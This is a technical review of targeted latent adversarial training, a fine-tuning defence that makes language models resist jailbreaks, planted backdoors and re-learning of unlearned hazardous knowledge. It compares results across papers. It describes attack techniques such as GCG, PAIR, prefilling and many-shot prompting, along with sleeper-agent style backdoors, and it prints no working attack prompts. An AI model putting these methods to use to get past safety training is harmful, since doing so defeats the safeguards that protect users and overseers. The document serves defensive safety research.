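# Targeted latent adversarial training as a defence against harmful behaviour in language models

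## Adversarial training and the behaviours it is meant to remove

Targeted latent adversarial training (targeted LAT) fine-tunes a large language model to stop producing a particular kind of unwanted output, such as instructions for building a bomb. During training, an optimisation procedure called the adversary alters the model's internal activations to push it toward the unwanted output. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite the alteration. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried using the method to resist jailbreaks, remove backdoors and unlearn dangerous or copyrighted knowledge in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The journal version, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2025), appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

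### From a prompt to a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all current models are transformers, which start by looking up a vector (a long list of numbers), called an embedding, for each token in the prompt. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer reads the current and earlier vectors, computes something from them, and adds the result to the vector already there, so researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

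The numbers computed between input and output are the model's activations, or latents. Sheshadri and colleagues write the whole model as two functions, one after the other:

$$\text{LLM}_\theta(x) = g_\theta(f_\theta(x))$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, f turns the text x into activations (one vector per token), and g turns those activations into probabilities for the next token. The model can be split into f and g at any layer. An attack can change either the text that goes into f or the activations that pass from f to g.

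Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. For language models this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the desired text. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability is 0.5, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each weight to lower the loss, and training consists of many small changes of this kind. Developers first pretrain a model this way on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as one that pairs harmful requests with refusals.

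### Jailbreaks, backdoors and unlearning

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developers trained it to withhold. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) lists several forms, including persuasive text, assumed personas, translation into languages with little training data, encoded prompts, ASCII art and strings that look like gibberish. Jailbreaks are hard to prevent largely because they vary so much, and a model trained against every known jailbreak can still fail on a new one.

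A backdoor (or trojan) is a harmful behaviour that someone has planted in a model, typically by adding poisoned examples to its training data. It appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, which can be almost anything. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot train on prompts that contain it. Ordinary safety training may fail to remove the backdoor or may even strengthen it, as Hubinger and colleagues found with their "sleeper agent" models.

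Unlearning means training a model to lose specified knowledge while keeping the rest. Researchers first pursued it for privacy and fair use of copyrighted text, and more recently have also used it to remove knowledge that could help someone do serious harm. An unlearned model may do badly on questions about the targeted subject but recover the knowledge after a little further fine-tuning, which is called re-learning.

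### Suppressed or removed?

These problems all raise the suspicion that fine-tuning often suppresses a behaviour without removing it. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may have lost the ability to explain it, or it may have kept the ability and learned to refuse. The two cases look the same on ordinary prompts, but an unusual prompt, a planted trigger or a few steps of further training reveals the difference.

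Sheshadri and colleagues cite four bodies of research in support of the suspicion. Interpretability research studies the computations inside a model. Representation engineering reads and steers a model's behaviour through its activations. Continual learning research examines what a model forgets when it trains on one task after another, and has found that large language models forget rather little. Research on fine-tuning includes some of the most direct evidence. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, for example, used a cheap form of fine-tuning to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

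*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gives the most explicit account of the mechanism. The researchers used small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance, because they had either compiled a program into the weights or trained the model on an artificial grammar. In one task, they took a model that could count how often one symbol occurs in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different symbol. In some of the fine-tuning data, they made the second count exceed the first by a constant, so a model can get all of those examples right by counting the old symbol and adding the constant.

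Jain and colleagues call such an addition a "wrapper", and found that fine-tuning usually produced one. The wrappers were often so localised that pruning a few weights or neurons could bring the original ability back. A linear readout of the activations could still recover the answers the pretrained model would have given. Further fine-tuning on a task that needed the old ability revived it after a few gradient steps.

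This may not fully carry over to commercial chat models. The researchers chose toy settings because nobody has a complete list of what a large model can do, and even their more realistic test used language models trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. But others have easily reversed safety training in full-sized models, as the wrapper account would predict.

Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesise that targeted LAT, which trains a model against altered activations, can better remove the neural circuitry behind an unwanted behaviour, because models represent features more abstractly in their latents than in their inputs. They say their results support this hypothesis but do not yet confirm it, and they leave the analysis of mechanisms to future work. Tests of re-learning come closer to settling the question than a fall in successful jailbreaks does, because they measure how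 much training it takes to bring the behaviour back. Successful jailbreaks would also fall if the behaviour were still there but harder to trigger.

### Adversarial training as a contest

The older idea on which LAT builds is adversarial training. Its standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked on image classifiers. A change to an image too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong label with high confidence. Mądry and colleagues therefore proposed to train on the worst such change available:

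$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out. Take an image x with its correct label y. The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation δ, within an allowed set S, that makes the loss L as high as possible; this is the attack. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights θ so that the loss stays low, on average over the data, even under that attack. In practice the two alternate. The adversary worsens the input, the model trains on the result, and the adversary starts again on the changed model. (For the inner step Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient and pulls δ back into S whenever it strays outside.)

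If the training succeeds completely, no perturbation in S fools the model, but this guarantee does not cover perturbations outside S. Even within S, the training succeeded only partly on harder images. The best network for CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, kept an accuracy of 46% against the strongest adversaries the researchers tested.

The inner problem is much harder for text than for images, because an adversary can brighten a pixel very slightly but can't make a similarly small change to a word like "bomb". The step from text to tokens is not differentiable, so the adversary cannot follow a gradient through the space of prompts and has to try substituting whole tokens.

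Adversarial training also has a different goal for chat models than for image classifiers. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out in *HarmBench* that someone attacking an image classifier looks for a small change that preserves the input's meaning, whereas someone attacking a chat model may use any prompt. Adversarial training makes a classifier's response smoother, but it has to restrict what a chat model will output at all.

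The search is also slow. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a leading attack of this kind, uses gradients to pick candidate token substitutions and then tests them. Mazeika and colleagues report that it takes 20 minutes to produce a single test case against a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, a data-centre processor. A thousand test cases would take about two weeks on one A100, and by the end of training on them, the model's weights would have changed and many of the attacks would be out of date.

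HarmBench's workaround, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 test cases and updates a few of them at each training step. Training still took 16 hours on eight A100s. R2D2 helped against every attack tested, but noticeably less against those that differed most from GCG.

### Perturbing activations instead of text

Activations are already vectors of real numbers, which removes the obstacle. The adversary can add a small vector δ to the residual stream and improve it by ordinary gradient steps, with no search over tokens. The model then computes g(f(x) + δ) where it would have computed g(f(x)), and training minimises

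$$\min_\theta \sum_i L(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i), y_i), \qquad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

where y is the desired answer and the bound ε limits the length of δ. Without a bound the adversary could simply swamp the model's computation, and no training would help.

Casper and colleagues perturb the residual stream only as a way to train the model. They are clear that they are not defending against attackers who do the same, since someone typing into a chatbot cannot access the residual stream. Their hypothesis is that many different prompts lead to a harmful answer through similar internal states, so a model trained to behave well in those states will also withstand prompts that nobody thought to write.

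Some of the states the adversary reaches will correspond to no real prompt. Casper and colleagues see this freedom as the reason latent training could cover failures that a search over inputs would miss. Training could also waste effort on states that never occur, so the choice of layer and of ε matters a great deal.

Latent adversarial training was used earlier in computer vision. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues applied it in 2018 to networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and others tried it at smaller scale. Several of these groups found that it improved both resistance to input attacks and accuracy on ordinary images. In language models, work from 2019 onward mostly perturbed the embeddings, which are the model's first latent state. Kitada and Iyatomi perturbed the attention mechanism, though only in small models of the BERT generation. A separate line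 of research showed that adding the right vector to a model's activations can change its high-level behaviour, but did not train models to resist such vectors. Casper and colleagues applied latent adversarial training to the residual stream of models with up to 7 billion parameters, using an adversary that only raised the loss on good behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the adversary a specific bad behaviour to elicit. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues also used a targeted adversary, but on the embeddings, and Zeng and colleagues used a targeted latent adversary only to remove backdoors.

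### Attacks and graders

To find out whether the training had made models harder to jailbreak, Sheshadri and colleagues used six attacks:

- **Direct requests** put the harmful question plainly, with no attempt at disguise.
- **PAIR** has a second language model write and revise the prompt in light of the target's replies.
- **Prefilling** supplies the opening words of the model's answer.
- **AutoPrompt** searches for a string of tokens to append to the request, guided by the target's gradients.
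- **GCG** does the same with a different rule for choosing candidate tokens.
- **Many-shot** attacks fill a long prompt with examples of the unwanted behaviour; the researchers combined them with GCG.

AutoPrompt and GCG require access to the model's weights, which an outsider has only if the developer has released them. PAIR requires only the ability to send prompts and read replies.

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that elicit the harmful behaviour; a lower rate means a more robust model. Mazeika and colleagues define it for N test cases x₁ to x_N aimed at a behaviour y as

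$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i c(f_T(x_i), y)$$

where f_T(x) is the model's reply, cut off after T tokens, and the grader c returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Small choices matter here. With the simple text-matching graders of earlier work, changing the length of the reply could move the rate by up to 30%, and HarmBench therefore fixes it at 512 tokens.

The choice of grader matters more. HarmBench's grader, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B, counts a clear attempt at the behaviour as a success even if the attempt is incompetent, such as malicious code with a bug in it. The reasoning is that a benchmark for safety training should measure willingness, and a model should not score as safer because it programs badly.

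Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to know how much use the reply would be to an attacker. They had noticed that many jailbreaks get past a model's refusals and yield vacuous or incoherent text, partly because the jailbreak itself degrades the model's abilities. Their grader, StrongREJECT, prompts a language model to judge whether the reply is a refusal and to rate how specific and how convincing it is, and combines the answers:

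$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Souly and colleagues compared several graders with human ratings of 1,361 replies, on a scale from 0 to 1 where both a refusal and a willing reply with no useful content score 0. A grader that only looked for phrases of refusal overstated success by 0.48 on average. StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.012 and HarmBench's grader by 0.013, so the two performed similarly on these replies.

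StrongREJECT and HarmBench's grader gave very different success rates for attacks on the models of Sheshadri and colleagues. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, before any further training, the many-shot attack had a success rate of 21% under StrongREJECT and 95% under HarmBench's grader. The rates for GCG were 17% and 42%. The graders' different standards probably explain part of the gap, since a small model under attack may well produce a willing but useless answer.

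Sheshadri and colleagues took their main results from StrongREJECT, the stricter of the two graders, but after reading replies by hand, they estimated that in some cases a majority of the attacks it marked as successful may have been false positives. The true success rates may therefore be lower than the published ones. They found similar overall trends under both graders, which makes the ranking of defences more trustworthy than any single percentage. The ranking is less reliable where two defences both score in the low single digits, because grading errors alone could account for a gap of a few points.

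## How a targeted adversary differs from an untargeted one

Targeted and untargeted LAT differ in how the adversary chooses the perturbation δ that it adds to the activations.

As before, f is the part of the model up to the activations and g is the rest. Let y be the desired answer, such as a refusal, and ỹ an unwanted one, such as instructions for building a bomb. An untargeted adversary looks for the δ that makes the desired answer as unlikely as possible:

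$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L(g(f(x) + \delta), y)$$

A targeted adversary looks for the δ that makes the unwanted answer as likely as possible:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L(g(f(x) + \delta), \tilde{y})$$

Either way, the weights then train to lower L(g(f(x) + δ), y), often with an extra term that pushes the model away from ỹ.

The untargeted objective needs only prompts with good answers. That suited Casper and colleagues, who wanted to defend against unforeseen failures, for which nobody could supply a ỹ. The targeted objective also needs examples of bad answers, so the developer must know at least roughly what to prevent. Casper and colleagues left this version to future work, but suggested that a developer could use it to train a model never to output any of a set of harmful strings, even against a "weakly-restricted" adversary (one with a large bound ε).

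The targeted adversary also has the harder task. The loss on an answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens. Suppose a refusal has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 1.1. If the untargeted adversary lowers one token's probability to 0.001 and leaves the others alone, the loss rises to about 7.9. Now suppose the harmful answer also has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, for a loss of about 23. If the targeted adversary raises one of them to 0.9, the loss only falls to about 21. It has to raise all ten to bring the loss down to 1.1.

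An untargeted adversary can score well by disrupting the prediction of a single token, and with a large enough perturbation bound ε it can scramble the activations. Casper and colleagues clipped the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed activations in the same batch, to make the attack less likely to end up in an irrelevant part of the latent space. A targeted adversary has less to gain from scrambling, because noise rarely produces a coherent harmful answer. It may therefore tolerate a larger bound, though that depends on the model and the layer.

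### An example with three outputs

A hypothetical model can respond to a harmful request only by refusing, complying or producing nonsense. It gives each response a raw score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The logits are 3 for refusing, 1 for complying and 0 for nonsense.

Suppose the bound ε leaves the adversary a choice of two perturbations. Perturbation A raises the logit for complying to 3, and perturbation B raises the logit for nonsense to 3. The probabilities are then as follows:

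| | Refuse | Comply | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Perturbation A | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.024 |
| Perturbation B | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.468 |

The untargeted adversary minimises the probability of refusal, so it selects B, which lowers that probability to 0.468, compared with 0.488 under A. The targeted adversary maximises the probability of compliance, so it selects A, which raises that probability to 0.488. Under B, the probability of compliance is only 0.063, which is lower than with no attack.

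The choice affects what the model learns. When training raises the probability of refusal, each gradient step pushes down the logit of every other response in proportion to that response's current probability. The push against complying has a strength of 0.488 under A but only 0.063 under B, where most of the training goes into suppressing nonsense. Ordinary training with no adversary would give a strength of 0.114, so in this example untargeted training discourages compliance less than training without any perturbation would.

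The untargeted adversary prefers B only narrowly. If A raised the logit for complying to 3.1 instead of 3, refusal would fall to 0.464 and both adversaries would pick A. An untargeted adversary may well elicit the harmful behaviour when that is the easiest way to prevent a refusal. If nonsense were impossible, the two adversaries would always agree, since anything that made refusal less likely would make compliance more likely by the same amount. But a real language model has a vast number of possible outputs, and most are neither a refusal nor a useful answer to a harmful request.

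### Why minimising and maximising are not the point

A targeted adversary differs from an untargeted one in that its objective contains information about ỹ. The untargeted objective also has a max where the targeted one has a min, but that is not what distinguishes them.

The example shows this if we add a second term to the defender's loss, −log(1 − P(comply)), which is high when compliance is likely. The total loss is then 1.39 under A and 0.82 under B. An adversary that maximises this loss picks A, as the targeted adversary did, because the loss now penalises compliance.

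With direct preference optimisation (DPO) the two kinds of adversary coincide exactly. DPO fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r. It compares the model with a frozen reference copy and computes a preference margin, which under a perturbation δ is

$$M(\delta) = \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(c \mid x, \delta)}{P_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(r \mid x, \delta)}{P_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)}$$

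where β is a positive constant. The margin is high when the model has come to favour the chosen answer more than the reference copy does. The loss is −log σ(M), where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as M rises.

When Sheshadri and colleagues combine LAT with DPO to remove backdoors, the adversary minimises the DPO loss with the labels flipped, so that the harmful answer counts as the chosen one. Swapping the chosen answer c and the rejected answer r changes the sign of the margin M, giving the adversary the loss −log σ(−M). This loss falls as M falls, so the adversary looks for the perturbation δ that minimises M. An adversary that maximised the defender's loss, −log σ(M), would also minimise M. Since both search the same set of perturbations, they have the same optimum.

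The two losses can still differ in how quickly they move the adversary. The gradient of the flipped loss carries a factor of σ(M), and the gradient of the defender's loss a factor of σ(−M). At M = 2, for instance, these factors are 0.88 and 0.12. Both losses move the adversary in the same direction, but an adversary that takes a few steps proportional to the gradient would get further with the flipped loss when the model already prefers the harmless answer. If the steps have a fixed length, this difference also disappears.

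DPO's margin also doesn't measure how likely the model is to produce nonsense. If the reference copy has the same logits as the unperturbed model in the example, the margin starts at 0. Perturbation A lowers it to −2β, while perturbation B leaves it at 0 because it makes refusing and complying less likely in the same proportion. Any adversary that works on the DPO loss would therefore choose A, whether it minimises or maximises that loss.

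A fair comparison of targeted and untargeted LAT has to keep the harmful answer out of the untargeted adversary's objective. Having the adversary maximise the defender's loss does not guarantee this, because that loss may already be defined in terms of the harmful behaviour.

### Results with the untargeted form

Casper and colleagues tested untargeted LAT on image classification, text classification and text generation. For each task, they fine-tuned a model on poisoned data to plant eight trojans, then fine-tuned it on clean data, with no examples of the triggers, while perturbing either the latents or the inputs. For the two text tasks, they applied the input perturbations to the embeddings, which is called embedding-space adversarial training (EAT). They also tried random latent perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones, to check whether the benefit came from the adversary's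 choice of δ or from noise in general.

They scored the models on clean data, on kinds of attack absent from training, and on the planted trojans. Making a model more robust often worsens its ordinary performance, so they ran each method with several values of ε, saved the model at several points in training, and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. These trade-offs form the Pareto frontier, on which no model is worse than another in both robustness and ordinary performance. A larger area under the frontier means better trade-offs overall.

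LAT did best on images. Casper and colleagues perturbed activations near the output end of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Four trojans were triggered by a small patch pasted into the image, and four by a natural feature that some images already contained. The test set included 18 kinds of attack that were not used in training. Every point on the Pareto frontiers came from LAT. It improved the area under the frontier 68% more than input-space training did for both the new attacks and the patch trojans, but only 1.5% more for the natural-feature trojans. In most runs, input-space training made the classifier more vulnerable to the new attacks.

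The advantage was much smaller in text classification. The researchers trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a BERT-family language model, to recognise descriptions of people being injured. Each trojan was a mislabelled example copied into the training data 250 times. They perturbed layer 3 of 24 and tested the model on human-written deceptive passages from an earlier study. LAT's gain in area was 1.1% greater than EAT's on these passages and 1.0% greater on the trojans. LAT did best among the models that balanced clean and robust performance most evenly, but not everywhere on the frontier.

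The text generation experiments are the closest to the later work on targeted LAT. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on a mixture of 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, to imitate how pretraining on web text exposes a model to harmful material. Each trojan was a keyword that triggered a nonsensical string. They then trained the model on 10,000 desirable examples while an adversary perturbed layer 4 of 32. Success meant a high loss on the undesirable text and the trojan strings, and a low loss on desirable text.

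They did this once with Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, which pairs preferred with rejected replies, and once with BeaverTails, whose replies are labelled for harmlessness. On the Anthropic data, no method could make the model forget the rejected replies without also making it worse on the preferred ones, probably because the two kinds were so similar. On BeaverTails, LAT was better than EAT at making the model forget harmful text. LAT removed trojans better on the Anthropic data, but EAT removed them better on BeaverTails, although the trojans were the same.

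In some configurations, fine-tuning the Llama model on clean data under perturbations made the trojans more entrenched, whether the perturbations were latent, embedding or random. Casper and colleagues also found LAT less predictable than input-space training and harder to configure. The results depended on the layer perturbed, and there was no principled way to choose the perturbation bound ε. They tried rescaling the bound because some neurons vary more than others, but saw no clear difference.

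Untargeted LAT usually did better than the alternatives, but by a large margin only for images. The generation experiments measured loss on fixed texts, and Casper and colleagues did not test whether the resulting models resisted jailbreaks.

### A direct comparison on jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues later compared the two adversaries on jailbreaks, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model. All the versions they trained received refusal training, which fine-tunes a model on harmful requests, each paired with a refusal to prefer and a harmful answer to avoid. Two versions also received EAT and LAT. One used a targeted latent adversary, which steered the model toward the harmful answer and away from the refusal, while the other used an untargeted one, which only steered the model away from the refusal.

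Attack success rates below come from the StrongREJECT grader, and the figures for the trained models are averages over three random seeds. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam that tests general knowledge.

| | Original model | Refusal training only | With untargeted LAT | With targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 37.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
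| Many-shot | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Direct requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 63.6% | 61.3% |

The targeted version did at least as well as the untargeted one against every attack. Both needed about nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training alone, so extra computation does not explain the gap between them.

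The largest gap was in prefilling. With untargeted LAT, the attack succeeded 37.5% of the time, nearly three times as often as after refusal training alone. The standard errors were below two percentage points, so chance variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the difference. Against GCG, untargeted LAT also did 3.7 points worse than refusal training. That gap is about three times its standard error but small enough for grading errors to matter.

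A targeted adversary might help against prefilling because it pushes the model during training toward states like the one a prefilled answer creates, where the model has already begun to comply. It is less clear why untargeted LAT left the model weaker than refusal training did, and Sheshadri and colleagues do not explain it. The three-output example suggests one possible mechanism. If the untargeted adversary mostly pushes the model toward outputs that are neither refusals nor harmful answers, the harmful answer becomes less likely during training and the gradient against it shrinks. The term in refusal training that pushes the model away from harmful answers would weaken for the same reason. Testing this would require examining the model's outputs under each adversary's perturbations.

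Untargeted LAT reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks to zero. It also did better than refusal training against PAIR, but refusal training had made the model more vulnerable to PAIR than it was originally. Untargeted LAT brought PAIR's success rate roughly back to its original level, and only targeted LAT lowered it further. The differences on AutoPrompt are too small to say much about, and direct requests had already stopped working after refusal training.

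Targeted LAT lowered accuracy on MMLU, a measure of general ability, by 2.6 points relative to refusal training alone, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Untargeted LAT lowered it by only 0.3 points. The loss from targeting did not clearly show up on other tests. On MT-Bench, which grades open-ended answers, targeted LAT scored 0.829 and the other two methods scored 0.836, a difference within the margin of error. All the versions complied with at least 99.8% of benign requests that resembled harmful ones in style. A developer worried about prefilling may accept a 2.6-point drop on MMLU to cut the attack's success rate from 37.5% to 6.8%. Untargeted LAT did as well against many-shot attacks with almost no loss in MMLU accuracy, so it may be enough for a developer worried only about those.

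The design leaves some uncertainty about the source of the differences. Sheshadri and colleagues do not specify whether they also made the embedding adversary untargeted. If it stayed targeted, the "untargeted" model still had some training against targeted attacks, and the figures may understate the effect of targeting. If they changed both adversaries, the figures show the combined effect of targeting in the embeddings and the latents. They also did not train a version with refusal training and EAT but without LAT, so the results do not show how much of the poor performance on prefilling came from the latent adversary.

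Tuning may matter too. An untargeted adversary can do a lot of damage with a small perturbation, so it may need a different ε from a targeted one. The best layers to perturb may also differ. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers spread through the network, whereas Casper and colleagues got their best results on Llama 2 from one early layer. Untargeted LAT might have done better with layers chosen for it.

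Two later papers each used one form of LAT without comparing it with the other. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examined a version of Llama 2 7B with perturbations at the fourth layer, as Casper and colleagues had recommended, and described targeted LAT as a further development. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) applied Sheshadri and colleagues' training procedure to four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, as a baseline for a different defence. The case for targeted over untargeted LAT therefore still rests largely on three seeds of one 8-billion-parameter model. The prefilling result is still large enough to take seriously, but the smaller gaps would need to be replicated on other models.

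## Choosing the adversary's competing task

The designer specifies a targeted adversary's competing task with a dataset of unwanted outputs and a loss that is low when the model produces them. Sheshadri and colleagues defined separate tasks for refusal training, backdoor removal and unlearning.

### Pairs of answers

For refusal training, let c be the refusal and r the harmful answer paired with a request x. The adversary looks for the perturbation δ, within the bound, that minimises

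$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(r \mid x, \delta) - \log\bigl(1 - P(c \mid x, \delta)\bigr)$$

The adversary's loss has a toward term, which falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely, and an away term, which falls as the refusal becomes less likely.

The away term and the untargeted objective both improve as the refusal becomes less likely, but the away term levels off. It is 4.6 when the refusal has a probability of 0.99, 0.7 at 0.5, and only 0.01 at 0.01. Lowering the probability further, from 0.01 to 0.0001, hardly changes the away term but would improve an untargeted adversary's score by 4.6. So once the targeted adversary has made the refusal unlikely, nearly all further progress has to come from making the harmful answer more likely.

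For backdoors, the adversary minimises the flipped DPO loss, −log σ(−M), where M is the preference margin of the harmless reply c over the harmful reply r. The reference probabilities in M do not depend on the perturbation δ, so the best perturbation is the one that most increases the ratio of P(r) to P(c). The harmful reply itself can remain unlikely. For example, if a perturbation makes the harmful reply 10 times less likely and the harmless one 100 times less likely, the ratio rises tenfold and the flipped DPO loss falls. Under the refusal-training loss, the same perturbation would raise the toward term by 2.3. If the harmless reply started at a probability of 0.5, the away term would fall by only 0.7, so the adversary's total loss would rise.

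### Text to be forgotten

In unlearning, the designer has a collection of text for the model to forget, and the adversary tries to make that text easier to predict:

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\sum_j \log P(t_j \mid t_{<j}, \delta)$$

Here t_j is the j-th token of a passage and t_{<j} is everything before it. This is the usual next-token pretraining loss, with no away term. There is no preferred alternative text to steer away from for dangerous biology, but there is for the Harry Potter books, because the unlearning method, Who's Harry Potter, trains the model on a version of the books with generic details in place of distinctive ones. Sheshadri and colleagues still used a toward-only adversary for the books, and did not report whether an away term would have helped.

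An adversary of this kind helps the model recall text. If a small perturbation is enough to recover a passage, the model probably still contained that knowledge. A large perturbation is much weaker evidence, because with a loose enough bound the adversary could in principle encode the upcoming words in the residual stream, and the model would then predict text it had never learned.

The adversary used the same next-token loss against both gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly, and RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which moves the model's activations on dangerous text toward a fixed random vector. With RMU, the adversary's loss is therefore of a different kind from the defender's. An adversary that merely opposed RMU's loss would push the activations away from the random vector in whatever direction was easiest, which might not restore any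 knowledge of biology. With the next-token loss, the adversary succeeds only if the model can predict the text again.

### Where the examples came from

Sheshadri and colleagues built the refusal-training dataset with three language models. They used Mistral-7B to generate harmful requests, prompting it with examples from an existing collection, AdvBench. They kept requests of intermediate length, grouped them by similarity and took one from each group to make the final set varied. They generated the harmful answers with Zephyr-7B-Beta, a version of Mistral-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to be helpful, and the refusals with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which they instructed to refuse. Since they were defending Llama 2 and Llama 3, the adversary steered each model toward harmful answers that a different model had generated.

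The backdoor experiments used five models that Rando and colleagues had tampered with so that a secret keyword made each one comply with harmful requests. The pairs of replies came from the "harmless" part of Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data (HH-RLHF), with the preferred reply as c and the rejected one as r. The experiments did not use any text that the backdoored models had produced in response to their triggers.

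For unlearning, the adversary's text came from the Harry Potter books and from the biology and cybersecurity documents that accompany WMDP. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer systems.

### How much the designer has to know

In each case the designer had to know what kind of output to prevent, but not what would trigger it. The backdoor experiment gives the clearest evidence. The adversary aimed at generic harmful replies to ordinary prompts, and the training still weakened all five backdoors, including those that DPO alone barely weakened. When Sheshadri and colleagues added approximate triggers that a red team had reconstructed, the results improved somewhat for every backdoor, so knowing the trigger helps but is not essential.

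The other experiments support the same conclusion. The refusal-training data consisted of plain requests, yet the resulting models also resisted prompts with adversarial suffixes and prompts rewritten by another model. For WMDP, the adversary targeted whole documents, while the evaluation used multiple-choice questions, a format absent from the documents.

However, these tests all involved fairly broad failures. Almost any collection of harmful replies will include compliance with harmful requests. A backdoor might instead make a coding assistant insert a security flaw into otherwise good programs. The rejected replies in HH-RLHF look nothing like that, so an adversary optimised to produce them would not be particularly likely to trigger this behaviour. The method would probably miss such a backdoor, but this is untested because none of the five backdoors was of this kind.

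A target can also be too hard to reach. If Zephyr's answer is so unlike anything Llama would write that no perturbation within the bound makes it likely, the perturbed model may keep refusing, which leaves training little to correct. This is also an inference from how the losses work. Sheshadri and colleagues say that the choice of dataset, the choice of layers and the size of the perturbation all influenced their results, but they do not compare datasets directly.

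Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that an adversary aiming at fixed harmful completions produces too narrow a range of bad behaviour, which limits how robust the model can become. Their adversary has no target and instead amplifies and diversifies shifts in the model's behaviour. They measure this variety with semantic entropy, which is high when a model's outputs differ in meaning. They report that this adversary elicits many kinds of harmful behaviour and that training against it improves resistance to jailbreaks. Semantic entropy does not measure harm, however, so a high score alone would not show that the adversary had found anything dangerous.

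This does not contradict the jailbreak results in favour of targeted LAT, because nothing in the untargeted adversary's objective there encouraged variety.

### Personality statements in place of harmful requests

Two papers from 2026 tested a competing task that does not mention harmful requests. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained on 66 statements from the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection of questionnaire items. The model should answer "I agree with this statement" to the 45 that describe good traits, such as "I choose words with care", and "I do not agree with this statement" to the 21 that describe sycophancy, malice or a tendency to make things up. The adversary pushes the model toward the opposite answer.

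The idea is that a language model can play many characters, and a jailbreak works by bringing out a bad one. If training makes a good character hard to dislodge, the model might refuse harmful requests even if that training included none.

Le and colleagues compared the method with targeted LAT on two models, using HarmBench requests. Among the attacks used, AutoDAN works from jailbreak templates, and TAP, like PAIR, rewrites the request in natural language. The table shows attack success rates.

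| | Llama 3 8B, original | With LAT | With personality statements | Llama 2 7B, original | With LAT | With personality statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 17% | 0% | 5% | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| GCG | 27% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 12% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 6% |
| AutoPrompt | 18% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% | 12% |
| PAIR | 25% | 2% | 3% | 15% | 0% | 11% |
| TAP | 26% | 6% | 6% | 21% | 1% | 20% |

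The personality statements worked almost as well as thousands of harmful requests on Llama 3 but did very little on Llama 2. A version that Le and colleagues tuned for robustness lowered GCG's success rate to 16% on Llama 2, but that model complied with only 60% of harmless requests, compared with 78% for the original.

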